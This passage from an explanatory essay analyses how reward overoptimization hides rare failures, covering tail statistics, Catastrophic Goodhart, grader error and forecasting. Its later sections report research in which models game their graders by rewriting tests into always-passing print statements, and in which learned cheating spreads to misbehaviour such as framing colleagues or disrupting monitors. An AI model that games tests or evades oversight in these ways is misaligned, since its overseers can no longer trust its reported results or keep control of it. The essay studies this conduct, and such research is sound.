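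Even widely spread thresholds can produce a sudden change for users, because developers release models at intervals. In the example with s = 1.5, suppose a company replaces a model at d = 4.5 with one at d = 7.5. The training curve between them is gentle, but 68% of the prompts go from good to bad on the day of the release.

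## How rare failures escape the curve

A rare failure can do enormous harm without visibly changing the average reward. Suppose a model gives a disastrous answer once in 100,000 uses, and each disaster lowers the gold reward for that answer by 1,000 standard deviations. This lowers the average by 1,000/100,000, or 0.01 standard deviations. Averaging 10,000 answers gives a standard error of 1/√10,000, which is also 0.01, so the shift is no larger than ordinary sampling noise.

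The chance that a sample of this size contains at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 10%. In the other 90% of samples, the average looks normal, and so does the error bar, because the experimenter calculates it from the same answers. The true standard deviation, including the disasters, is about 3.3 instead of 1. A disaster in the sample lowers the average by 0.1, so that point on the reward curve falls well below its neighbours, and an experimenter could easily take it for a glitch.

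If people then use the model 100 million times, about 1,000 disasters happen.

The calculation also assumes that the gold model's score for a disastrous answer is low enough to reflect how bad the disaster is. If it scores the disastrous answer only 5 standard deviations below average, the mean falls by 0.00005, and it would take about 1.6 billion answers to make that shift twice the standard error.

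### What zero failures can show

Counting failures is more informative than averaging scores, but a count of zero is still consistent with a wide range of failure rates. If each answer fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n answers is (1 − p)^n. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n answers with no failures, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

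| Answers checked, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

Medical researchers use the rule when nobody in a drug trial had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from zero events that a drug doesn't cause the effect, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. Similarly, a grader that can't recognise a dangerous answer will report zero failures even when the model gives dangerous answers.

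*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 200 of the 10,000 prompts are about medicines, the upper limit for those prompts is 1.5%, compared with 0.03% for the full set. The true rates may be far lower than these limits.

Measuring a rare failure rate takes even more answers than ruling out a high one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that a failure with probability μ occurs on average once in every 1/μ ordinary runs. For an AI agent that works for hours on each task, even 10,000 runs may be too expensive. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, which it describes as too rare to estimate by plain sampling.

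### A small step on the horizontal axis

The horizontal axis of a reward curve can also conceal a large change in a rare output. Suppose training raises an output's probability from q, one in a billion, to p, one in a thousand, and scales all other outputs down equally. The KL divergence is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≈ 0.013 nats.

The output has become a million times more likely, but the KL divergence is about a fifteenth of the 0.19 nats that best-of-n produces with two draws. If the output's probability rises only to one in 100,000, the KL divergence is 0.00008 nats, yet the expected number of cases in 100 million uses still rises from 0.1 to 1,000.

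This quantifies Gao and colleagues' remark about small, well-aimed changes. A larger KL budget rules out very little. A budget of 10 nats, roughly the largest KL divergence in their best-of-n experiment, would alone allow a one-in-a-billion output to make up half of all answers.

Best-of-n couldn't do this, because it can multiply the probability of an output by at most n. Even 1,000 draws would raise a probability of one in a billion only to one in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, but it has difficulty finding the output. A training run that samples a million answers has a 0.1% chance of producing a particular one-in-a-billion output, and the algorithm can't reward an answer that the model never gives. A large increase would therefore probably have to come indirectly, for example from rewarding similar but more common answers. A low KL divergence doesn't rule out such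 a change, but that doesn't mean training is likely to cause one.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail because changing rare outputs increases it only slightly. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of an answer and X is the proxy's error. Whether the penalty fails depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size increases.

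An error X is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(sx) P(X > x) goes to infinity for every s > 0. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while a power law in which errors above x become eight times rarer each time x doubles is heavy-tailed.

Suppose heavy-tailed errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed too, and that its average under the starting model is zero. Kwa and colleagues choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of answers with rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c. They keep the relative probabilities of those answers the same and scale down the probabilities of all the others. Since the answers above the threshold each have a reward of more than t and together have probability c/t, they contribute at least c to the average reward.

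The KL cost is at most about

(c/t) log(c / (t P(U > t))).

As t grows, the favoured answers become rarer under the starting model, so raising them to a given probability takes more KL divergence. But the new model can reach the same average proxy reward by giving them less often. With a heavy tail, log(1/P(U > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the total KL goes to zero. The average proxy reward can therefore rise by any amount with arbitrarily little KL.

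The table illustrates this for c = 10, which raises the average by at least 10 in every row. The power law has P(U > t) = t⁻³, and the exponential has P(U > t) = e⁻ᵗ.

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL cost with the power law | KL cost with the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |

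If true utility is light-tailed, a vanishing KL divergence can't produce a lasting gain in average true utility. The proxy reward then goes to infinity while true utility approaches a value no higher than the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, but "catastrophic" here means only that true utility doesn't improve on the starting model's. It doesn't imply catastrophe in Marklund and colleagues' sense, which compares the result with deploying no AI system. If the starting model was a useful assistant, the optimized one may be too, with wasted training as the only loss.

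However, the same construction works with losses in place of rewards. If the starting model's answers produce heavy-tailed losses, a model can have an arbitrarily large average loss with almost no KL divergence from the starting model. Kwa and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their first theorem. Like their own result, it doesn't show that training would find such a model.

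They are fairly cautious about whether training would find the low-KL solution. With an ordinary KL penalty, they think proxy reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, which might still allow real gains. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL limit, because a model can then raise its proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme and giving up quality elsewhere.

A bounded reward would prevent the problem, but it can cause others. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with capped rewards and penalties, which would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

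### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also analyse a different kind of optimization, which keeps only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error in the proxy is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average utility returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. With light tails, a very high proxy reward usually requires both a good answer and a favourable error, but with heavy tails it is more likely to come from one enormous error, which provides no evidence that the answer is good.

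Average utility can't fall below its starting value here, because independent errors never make a high-scoring answer worse than average in expectation. With heavy-tailed errors, utility plotted against the threshold would rise and then fall back to its starting level, but the fall could be quite gradual rather than sudden.

If the errors are independent of utility and sufficiently light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, average utility increases without limit. This seems to conflict with the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, since the reward models Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors aren't independent of utility, though they say OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open models they tested.

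Kwa and colleagues give an example of how proxy errors that depend on utility can cause trouble. True utility follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 for answers whose utility lies between −1 and 1, and no errors for any other answer. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. But the highest scores almost all go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, because answers good enough to earn those scores without error are rarer. They say that average utility goes to 0 as the score threshold rises. The limit seems to be 1 instead, since the likeliest high scorers are at the top of the mediocre range, but either way the gain in utility stops growing.

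Kwa and colleagues tested Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B to see which kind of tail real reward models have. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, with Starling, another 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's text both looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

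A sample of 16,000 answers provides little information about scores that occur less than once in 10,000 answers, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring sequences with an algorithm designed to find adversarial text. The highest-scoring sequence had a reward of about 2.2, but its log-probability under Llama was around −1,340. A model that gave this answer 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This exploit is far too rare and too weak to cause catastrophic Goodhart, though a better search might find others.

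More recent work found heavier tails under attack. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes an experiment in which an attacker searches for token sequences that exploit a reward model. With a KL penalty, the attack produced a heavier upper tail of rewards, and gains in the target reward didn't match an outside gold reward. Replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence reduced both problems. The Rényi divergence of order α is

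(1/(α − 1)) log Σ π(y)^α π₀(y)^(1−α),

which gives much more weight to outputs whose probability has risen by a large factor. For the change from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the Rényi divergence of order 4 is 11.5 nats, whereas the KL divergence is 0.013. For best-of-n with two draws, it is only 0.39. A developer who tracked both divergences would therefore have a better chance of noticing a concentrated change. But neither measures harm, and a Rényi penalty would discourage a rare excellent answer just as strongly as a rare disastrous one.

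### Forecasting the worst prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures of language models before they happen, as designers must for Rasmussen's rarest class of accidents. For each prompt, they estimate the probability that the model fails, which they call the elicitation probability, instead of recording whether it fails in a single test. Prompts with failure probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion would both usually look safe in a single test, but their elicitation probabilities show that the first is riskier.

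They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores from an evaluation. They then plot the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed each score, fit a straight line and extend it to rarer prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, predicts that many distributions have a nearly straight tail on such a plot.

To see what the straight line implies, suppose −log p halves with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

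| Prompts | Typical failure probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001% |
| 100 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 37% |

Someone who tested each of 100 prompts once would probably see no failures, yet the forecast for 100,000 prompts includes one that fails more than a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a normal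 distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

The forecasts improved with more data. With 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would exceed a 50% failure rate.

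They also forecast how different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would affect its choices on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no system prompt in the evaluation had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when developers need forecasts most. The simpler method did only slightly worse in these cases, with an error of 18 points.

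Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all prompts, and found that it can be high even if no single prompt fails often. In the example at the start of this section, if every prompt had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, there would still be about 1,000 disasters in 100 million uses.

### Estimating rare answers to one prompt

Forecasts of this kind require an accurate failure probability for each prompt, and estimating these by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling instead in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They build an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They sample from this version, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability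 under the unsafe version. If an answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original and 1 in 10 under the unsafe version, it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Testing a model once per request can miss many harmful answers. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. The ranking of models also changed, since Llama-3.1-8B did no worse than Qwen2.5-7B in the single test but gave harmful answers to more requests after 10,000 samples.

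Importance sampling matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Estimates of lower probabilities are harder to check, because the brute-force estimates used only 10,000 samples. The method depends on the unsafe version failing in the same ways as the original. If the original has a kind of failure that the unsafe version almost never produces, the sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

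Angell and colleagues then had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful rewording. The 28% comes from the worst of 25 rewordings of a selected request, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a measurement on one prompt can greatly understate the risk from another with nearly the same meaning.

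They also used extreme value theory to predict the worst case on unseen requests from estimates on an evaluation set, and the predictions were accurate. However, this was an easier test than forecasting a real deployment. The evaluation set contained 30% of the 7,725 rewordings, and the other 70%, only a little over twice as many, stood in for deployment. If they split the rewordings individually, as their description suggests, almost every original request had at least one version in the evaluation set.

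Another approach divides a rare event into more common stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes a method that multiplies conditional probabilities over a series of score levels. If each level is reached by one in ten of the answers that reached the previous one, nine levels give an estimate of one in a billion. The stages don't have to be independent, because each probability is conditional on reaching the previous level. But someone still has to find a score that increases as answers get closer to the failure.

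### When the tail changes shape

A straight-line forecast assumes that the tail continues in the same way beyond the evaluation. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) divide the error of Jones and colleagues' forecast into random noise, curvature of the tail and the effect of rare kinds of prompt missing from the evaluation. Noise usually makes forecasts slightly too high, which is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34% of theirs were underestimates. Missing kinds of prompt, however, make forecasts too low.

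Suppose one prompt in a hundred million leads a model to comply with a request it should refuse. A million evaluation prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion uses would include about a hundred. If the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts is unrelated to its behaviour on these, no method that uses only ordinary prompts can predict the failures. Importance sampling over answers to the evaluation prompts doesn't help, because those prompts don't include the dangerous ones.

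Schwarzer and Niekum also found underestimates with real users' prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one illustration, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for a set of only 2,050 prompts.

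Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment, then penalise the difference between the forecast and the worst simulated results. A separate rule prevents the model from reducing this difference by becoming riskier. The squared forecast error on new prompts fell by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated grid with rare traps. In both, the worst-case risk fell about as much as, or more than, it did when they trained directly against it.

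This is encouraging, but it makes forecast error a training target. The tests used new prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts, so they don't show that the forecast would stay accurate if users invented a new kind of attack.

Tail methods recover a smooth and partly predictable quantity that the average gold reward leaves out. Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts over increases of up to three orders of magnitude in the number of prompts. They expect the methods to extend to billions of prompts but didn't test that. They also assumed that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The methods require someone to specify the failure in advance and recognise it when it happens, and they forecast the probability of the failure but not the size of the loss.

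These forecasts are hard to apply to overoptimization because they extend along the number of prompts for a fixed model, whereas a reward curve extends along the amount of optimization. Schwarzer and Niekum's results show that training can change the shape of the tail, so a forecast made before further training may not apply afterwards. Suppose two checkpoints have the same failure probability, p, of 0.03% on the worst of 100 prompts. If −log p halves with each tenfold increase in prompts at the first checkpoint and falls by a factor of four at the second, the worst of 100,000 prompts fails 37% of the time at the first and 88% at the second. Finding out whether this rate of decline changes gradually during optimization would require estimating the tail again at many checkpoints, and none of these experiments did so along a reward curve.

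## Abrupt changes observed in training

Gao and colleagues worried that phase changes might break the smooth trends, and there was a precedent. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) had trained simulated agents on flawed rewards, and in some cases, agents above a certain size adopted a different and worse strategy. Researchers have since found other rapid changes in behaviour under flawed rewards, though these changes are sharp in different senses.

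### Larger agents with different strategies

Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: steering self-driving cars, setting Covid restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with a hundred to ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, and measured the true reward each one earned. Larger networks earned less true reward with five of the nine proxies, and the drop was sudden in four of those five cases.

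One of the four cases involves cars merging onto a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks merged the car they controlled, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp. For example, if merging slowed all twenty cars to 27 metres per second, the average speed would be 27. If one car stood still and the other nineteen drove at 30, the average would be 28.5, so the proxy would improve even though the stopped car would never finish its commute.

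In the Covid simulation, the proxy left out the political damage caused by restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before many infections appeared in hospitals, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restriction low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward includes the political damage, so even a sudden change of strategy may do limited harm.

In the fifth case, Pan and colleagues saw the true reward fall gradually, with no phase transition. Larger networks reduced the diabetic patient's health risk by giving more insulin, but the insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented.

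The four sudden cases are threshold effects, in which a modest increase in network size changes the strategy that training ends with. Each point on the plots is a separately trained network, so these cases don't show that any one agent changed abruptly during training. When Pan and colleagues varied training time on an Atari proxy, the true reward rose with the proxy and later fell, but they don't describe the fall as sudden.

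The claim also rests on few networks. Pan and colleagues later tested methods for detecting misbehaviour on some of these networks, with 10 to 23 for each traffic or Covid proxy. If ten networks are spread evenly over a thousandfold range of sizes, each has about twice as many parameters as the one before. A strategy that changed gradually as the network doubled in size would then look like a jump. For example, an agent could block the merging car 30% of the time at one size and 70% at a slightly larger one.

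### A corner in the path of optimization

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) give a geometric reason why the true reward can start to fall at a particular point. They describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. If there are finitely many actions and situations, the possible behaviours form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Any reward is a linear function on this solid, so it rises at a constant rate in a fixed direction.

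Optimization moves the behaviour in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When the behaviour reaches a face of the solid, it can't continue in that direction, so it turns and moves along the face. The true reward may rise before the turn and fall after it.

Suppose a customer service agent solves x problems and sends y unnecessary messages an hour, where x can be at most 1 and y at most 3. The proxy is x + y, because both look like activity. The true reward is 3x − y, because the messages waste people's time. If x and y start at zero, the proxy rises fastest when they increase together, so the agent moves to x = 1 and y = 1, and the true reward rises from 0 to 2. The agent then can't solve more problems, but it can still send more messages. As y grows from 1 to 3, the proxy rises from 2 to 4 and the true reward falls back to 0.

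In this example, the true reward changes continuously but its slope jumps, so its plot has a corner where the curves of Gao and colleagues have a rounded top. The geometry therefore explains why the reward turns abruptly from rising to falling, though the decline is still gradual.

It can also produce a threshold effect. Suppose the proxy is x + 0.01y. Full optimization still ends with three messages an hour and a true reward of 0. If the proxy is x − 0.01y, the agent sends no messages and earns a true reward of 3. The two proxies differ in direction by about one degree. Karwowski and colleagues found the same kind of switch in a small example, where the final behaviour "snaps" to a different corner once the angle between the proxy and the true reward passes a critical value. Weak optimization is safer near such a threshold. With x + 0.01y, sending messages adds so little proxy reward that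 a developer who stopped early would lose almost nothing.

To find out how common these declines are, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, and paired each true reward with proxies at various distances from it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

They also derived a rule for when to stop. Given an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, the rule stops optimization when the proxy's gain per unit of distance gets too small for that angle. In the customer service example, the proxy x + y gains 1.41 per unit of distance before the corner and 1 after it. The angle is 63 degrees, so the rule requires a gain of at least 1.26 and stops at the corner. In the experiments, this rule prevented every decline but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on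 the environment. A developer would also have to estimate the angle, and if the estimate is too low, the rule is no longer guaranteed to prevent a decline.

I expect the corners to be mostly invisible in a language model's reward curve. A language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so training bends around a corner without quite reaching it. Training would also turn at different times for different prompts, and averaging over the prompts would smooth the curve further.

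### A grader that is wrong slightly too often

In coding and mathematics, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic grader, such as a set of tests for a program. These graders accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied whether such errors only slow training down or also change where it ends. The result depends on

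J = TPR − FPR.

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A perfect grader has J = 1, and one that accepts answers at random has J = 0. If J is negative, the grader accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

Rad and colleagues analysed GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used training algorithm. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Answers that score above the group's average then become more likely. If p is the probability of a bad answer, its average rate of change is

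dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the grader's marks. One factor of p(1 − p) appears because the algorithm learns from the contrast between good and bad answers, so it learns little when nearly all answers are of one kind. The other appears because the same adjustment to the model changes a probability most when it is near 50%.

Everything on the right-hand side except J and the minus sign is positive, so bad answers die out if J is above zero, however noisy the grader is, and take over if J is below zero.

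Suppose one grader accepts 55% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, so J = +0.05, and another has these rates swapped, so J = −0.05. If both runs start with 50% wrong answers and the learning rate is set so that the first 10 percentage points of change take 100 steps, the equation gives these results.

| Training steps | Bad answers if J = +0.05 | Bad answers if J = −0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
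| 100 | 40% | 60% |
| 300 | 25% | 75% |
| 810 | 10% | 90% |
| 6,600 | 1% | 99% |

This is a clear threshold effect, because a small change in the grader reverses the final outcome. Each run still changes gradually, and the last few points take thousands of steps. A smooth curve from a run with J = +0.05 would not show that a slightly worse grader leads to total failure.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They added random errors to the grader and trained for 1,410 steps, with five runs for each setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems on the first attempt.

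| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The outcome changes direction around J = 0. But the table has only one negative value and none between 0 and 0.3, so the reversal between +0.05 and −0.05 is a prediction of the theory, not a measurement.

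The collapse at J = −0.1 is also surprisingly complete. For a single prompt, the equation implies that falling from 12.8% correct to 0.16% takes over 60 times as long as falling to 6.4%, so something else probably contributed. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer answers, which hit the length limit and get no reward even if they would have been correct. This would lower J further.

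The theory's threshold depends on training without a KL penalty, as in these experiments. With a penalty, the share of bad answers settles where the reward's pull balances the penalty's pull back toward the starting model, and this level changes continuously as J passes zero. In one illustrative case that starts with 50% bad answers, a weak penalty gives 12% bad answers at J = +0.05 and 88% at J = −0.05. A penalty ten times as strong gives 38% and 62%. Lambert lists recent training recipes that drop the KL penalty, which would otherwise make the change around J = 0 more gradual.

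The experiments also kept the grader's error rates fixed, which is a more serious limitation for reward hacking. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct programs and 5% of ordinary wrong ones, so J = 0.85. If one program in a million exits early in a way that always passes, it has almost no effect on J. But it passes more reliably than a correct program, so once the model has sampled it a few times, training can favour it over everything else. If it eventually replaces all the other wrong programs, the false-positive rate rises to 100% and J falls to −0.1. Rad and colleagues' equation allows the error rates to change during training, but they leave studying such changes to future work. A high J at the start is therefore reassuring only if the grader's error rates stay roughly the same.

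### Fast growth that looks like a cliff

An exploit that earns more reward than the alternatives can spread through a model's answers much as an advantageous gene spreads through a population. In the simplest case, its odds, meaning its share divided by the share of all other answers, grow at a constant rate r. If the odds are o at the start, the share after t steps is

x(t) = o eʳᵗ / (1 + o eʳᵗ).

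This is a logistic curve. Suppose the exploit starts at one answer in a million and its odds rise at 10% a step, continuously compounded.

| Training step | Share of answers that use the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 46 | 0.01% |
| 92 | 1% |
| 115 | 9% |
| 138 | 50% |
| 161 | 91% |
| 184 | 99% |

The share takes about 92 steps to go from 1% to 99%, since log(99 × 99)/0.1 is 91.9. A developer who checks the model every 100 steps would find practically no exploits at step 0, about 2% at step 100 and 99.8% at step 200. The exploit's odds grew at the same rate throughout, so this is only a steep change, even though it looks like a cliff at these checks.

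The exploit's share of answers also stays below 1% for the first 92 steps. A sample of 256 answers would probably contain no examples of the exploit until its share rose above about 0.3%, around step 79. By then, the exploit is 2,700 times as common as it was at the start.

Real exploits may not grow at a constant rate. Under Rad and colleagues' equation, if an exploit always passes and every other answer fails, the exploit's odds grow about five times as fast when it makes up 50% of answers as when it makes up 1%. It would stay rare for longer and then become common more abruptly than on the logistic curve.

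Infrequent measurements make it hard to recognise this kind of growth in published results. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which presents a small test environment for reward hacking, reports that Qwen3-8B exploited the tests in 3% of its visibly passing answers on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, after fine-tuning on example solutions, and in 17% after reinforcement learning. The paper describes this as a jump, but with only one measurement after each stage, the rate could have risen within a few training steps or steadily throughout the run.

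Averaging over runs makes a steep climb look gentle, because the same training recipe can produce exploits at different times in different runs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found this variation in timing in a collection of 325 coding runs.

### Exploits that disappear and return

The use of exploits can fall before it becomes dominant, whereas a logistic curve only rises. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) studied two small models, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, although nobody told them to.

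Training went through three phases in both models, and the pattern held across five random seeds for each.

In roughly the first 10 steps, the models gained nothing from rewriting the tests because, in many answers, they replaced the originals with new tests that their own programs couldn't pass. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success. They then went back to replacing the tests, this time with simple print statements, which can't fail. This version of the exploit dominated the rest of the run.

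Someone who extrapolated from steps 10 to 25 would have concluded that the hacking was going away, and testing the models only at the start and at step 100 would have missed the honest phase. The final takeover was also steep, since it happened within a run of only 200 steps.

Wu and Tang argue that the models returned to hacking because honest solutions earned too little reward. They tested this by switching to easy and medium problems. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still returned to hacking. They also limited how many correct answers could influence each training step. As they lowered this limit from 50 to 10, the honest phase got shorter in both models.

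The Phi-4-mini result suggests a threshold effect, in which the difficulty of the problems determines whether hacking takes over. But replacing hard problems with easy ones is a large change. To find a threshold, Wu and Tang would have had to vary the difficulty in small steps and look for a point where the final outcome switches.

It is less clear why the second kind of exploit worked when the first hadn't. Wu and Tang suggest that trying to solve the problems honestly taught the models what a passing answer looks like. Another possibility is that the print statements were there from early on but were too rare to notice and took until step 25 to spread. If honest practice is necessary, removing it should delay the successful exploit. But lowering the limit on correct answers made the exploit arrive sooner, which seems to me weak evidence that the models didn't need much honest practice.

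The damage was large on the kind of problem used in training and much smaller elsewhere. After training, Phi-4-mini rewrote the tests on 99.9% of new LeetCode problems when it had access to them. Without access, it solved 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for a version trained without access to the tests. It evidently kept much of its general programming ability, since it still solved 57.3% of HumanEval problems, compared with 68.2% for the other version.

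Wu and Tang made the exploit available deliberately. Their proposed remedy penalises answers during training when the model's internal activations suggest it is taking a shortcut, though they acknowledge that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler. Two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, also came to hack on most problems, rewriting the tests on 79% and 75% of new ones. But Wu and Tang used these models mainly to test their remedy, and describe the three phases only for Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B.

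### Hacking that spreads to other behaviour

An exploit is more worrying if learning it also changes how a model behaves outside the task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They first taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either by describing them in the prompt or by training it on synthetic documents about them. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process that could be exploited in these ways. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on unrelated tests.

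If several kinds of bad behaviour appear together when one exploit spreads, failures that seem independent may share a cause. A reward curve for the coding tasks wouldn't measure the failures unrelated to coding, and it would be rising as they appeared, because cheating earns reward.

Outside researchers can't repeat this experiment exactly because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights or full details of its training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) therefore rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models, Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). The tasks were programming contest problems with three built-in exploits.

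When the prompt described the exploits and told the models not to use them, all four models learned to use them under most of the KL penalty strengths tried. When the models knew about the exploits only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to use them, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

Misbehaviour on the other tests was much less consistent. The table shows the Olmo runs that learned about the exploits from documents. Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption are two of the six tests.

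| Run | Average over six tests | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the first run, one test accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points in the average. The model misbehaved in most cases on that test and rarely on the others, so calling the model 12.8% misaligned would be misleading. The two Olmo 7B runs differ by 26 points on the same test, although only the random seed changed.

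Golechha and colleagues compared these models with others that had the same training but no working exploits. The increase in misbehaviour was statistically significant for Olmo 32B but less clear for Olmo 7B, because the 7B comparison model had also become slightly worse. The synthetic documents alone made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found with its own model. Some of the misbehaviour may therefore come from training on documents about cheating rather than from learning to cheat.

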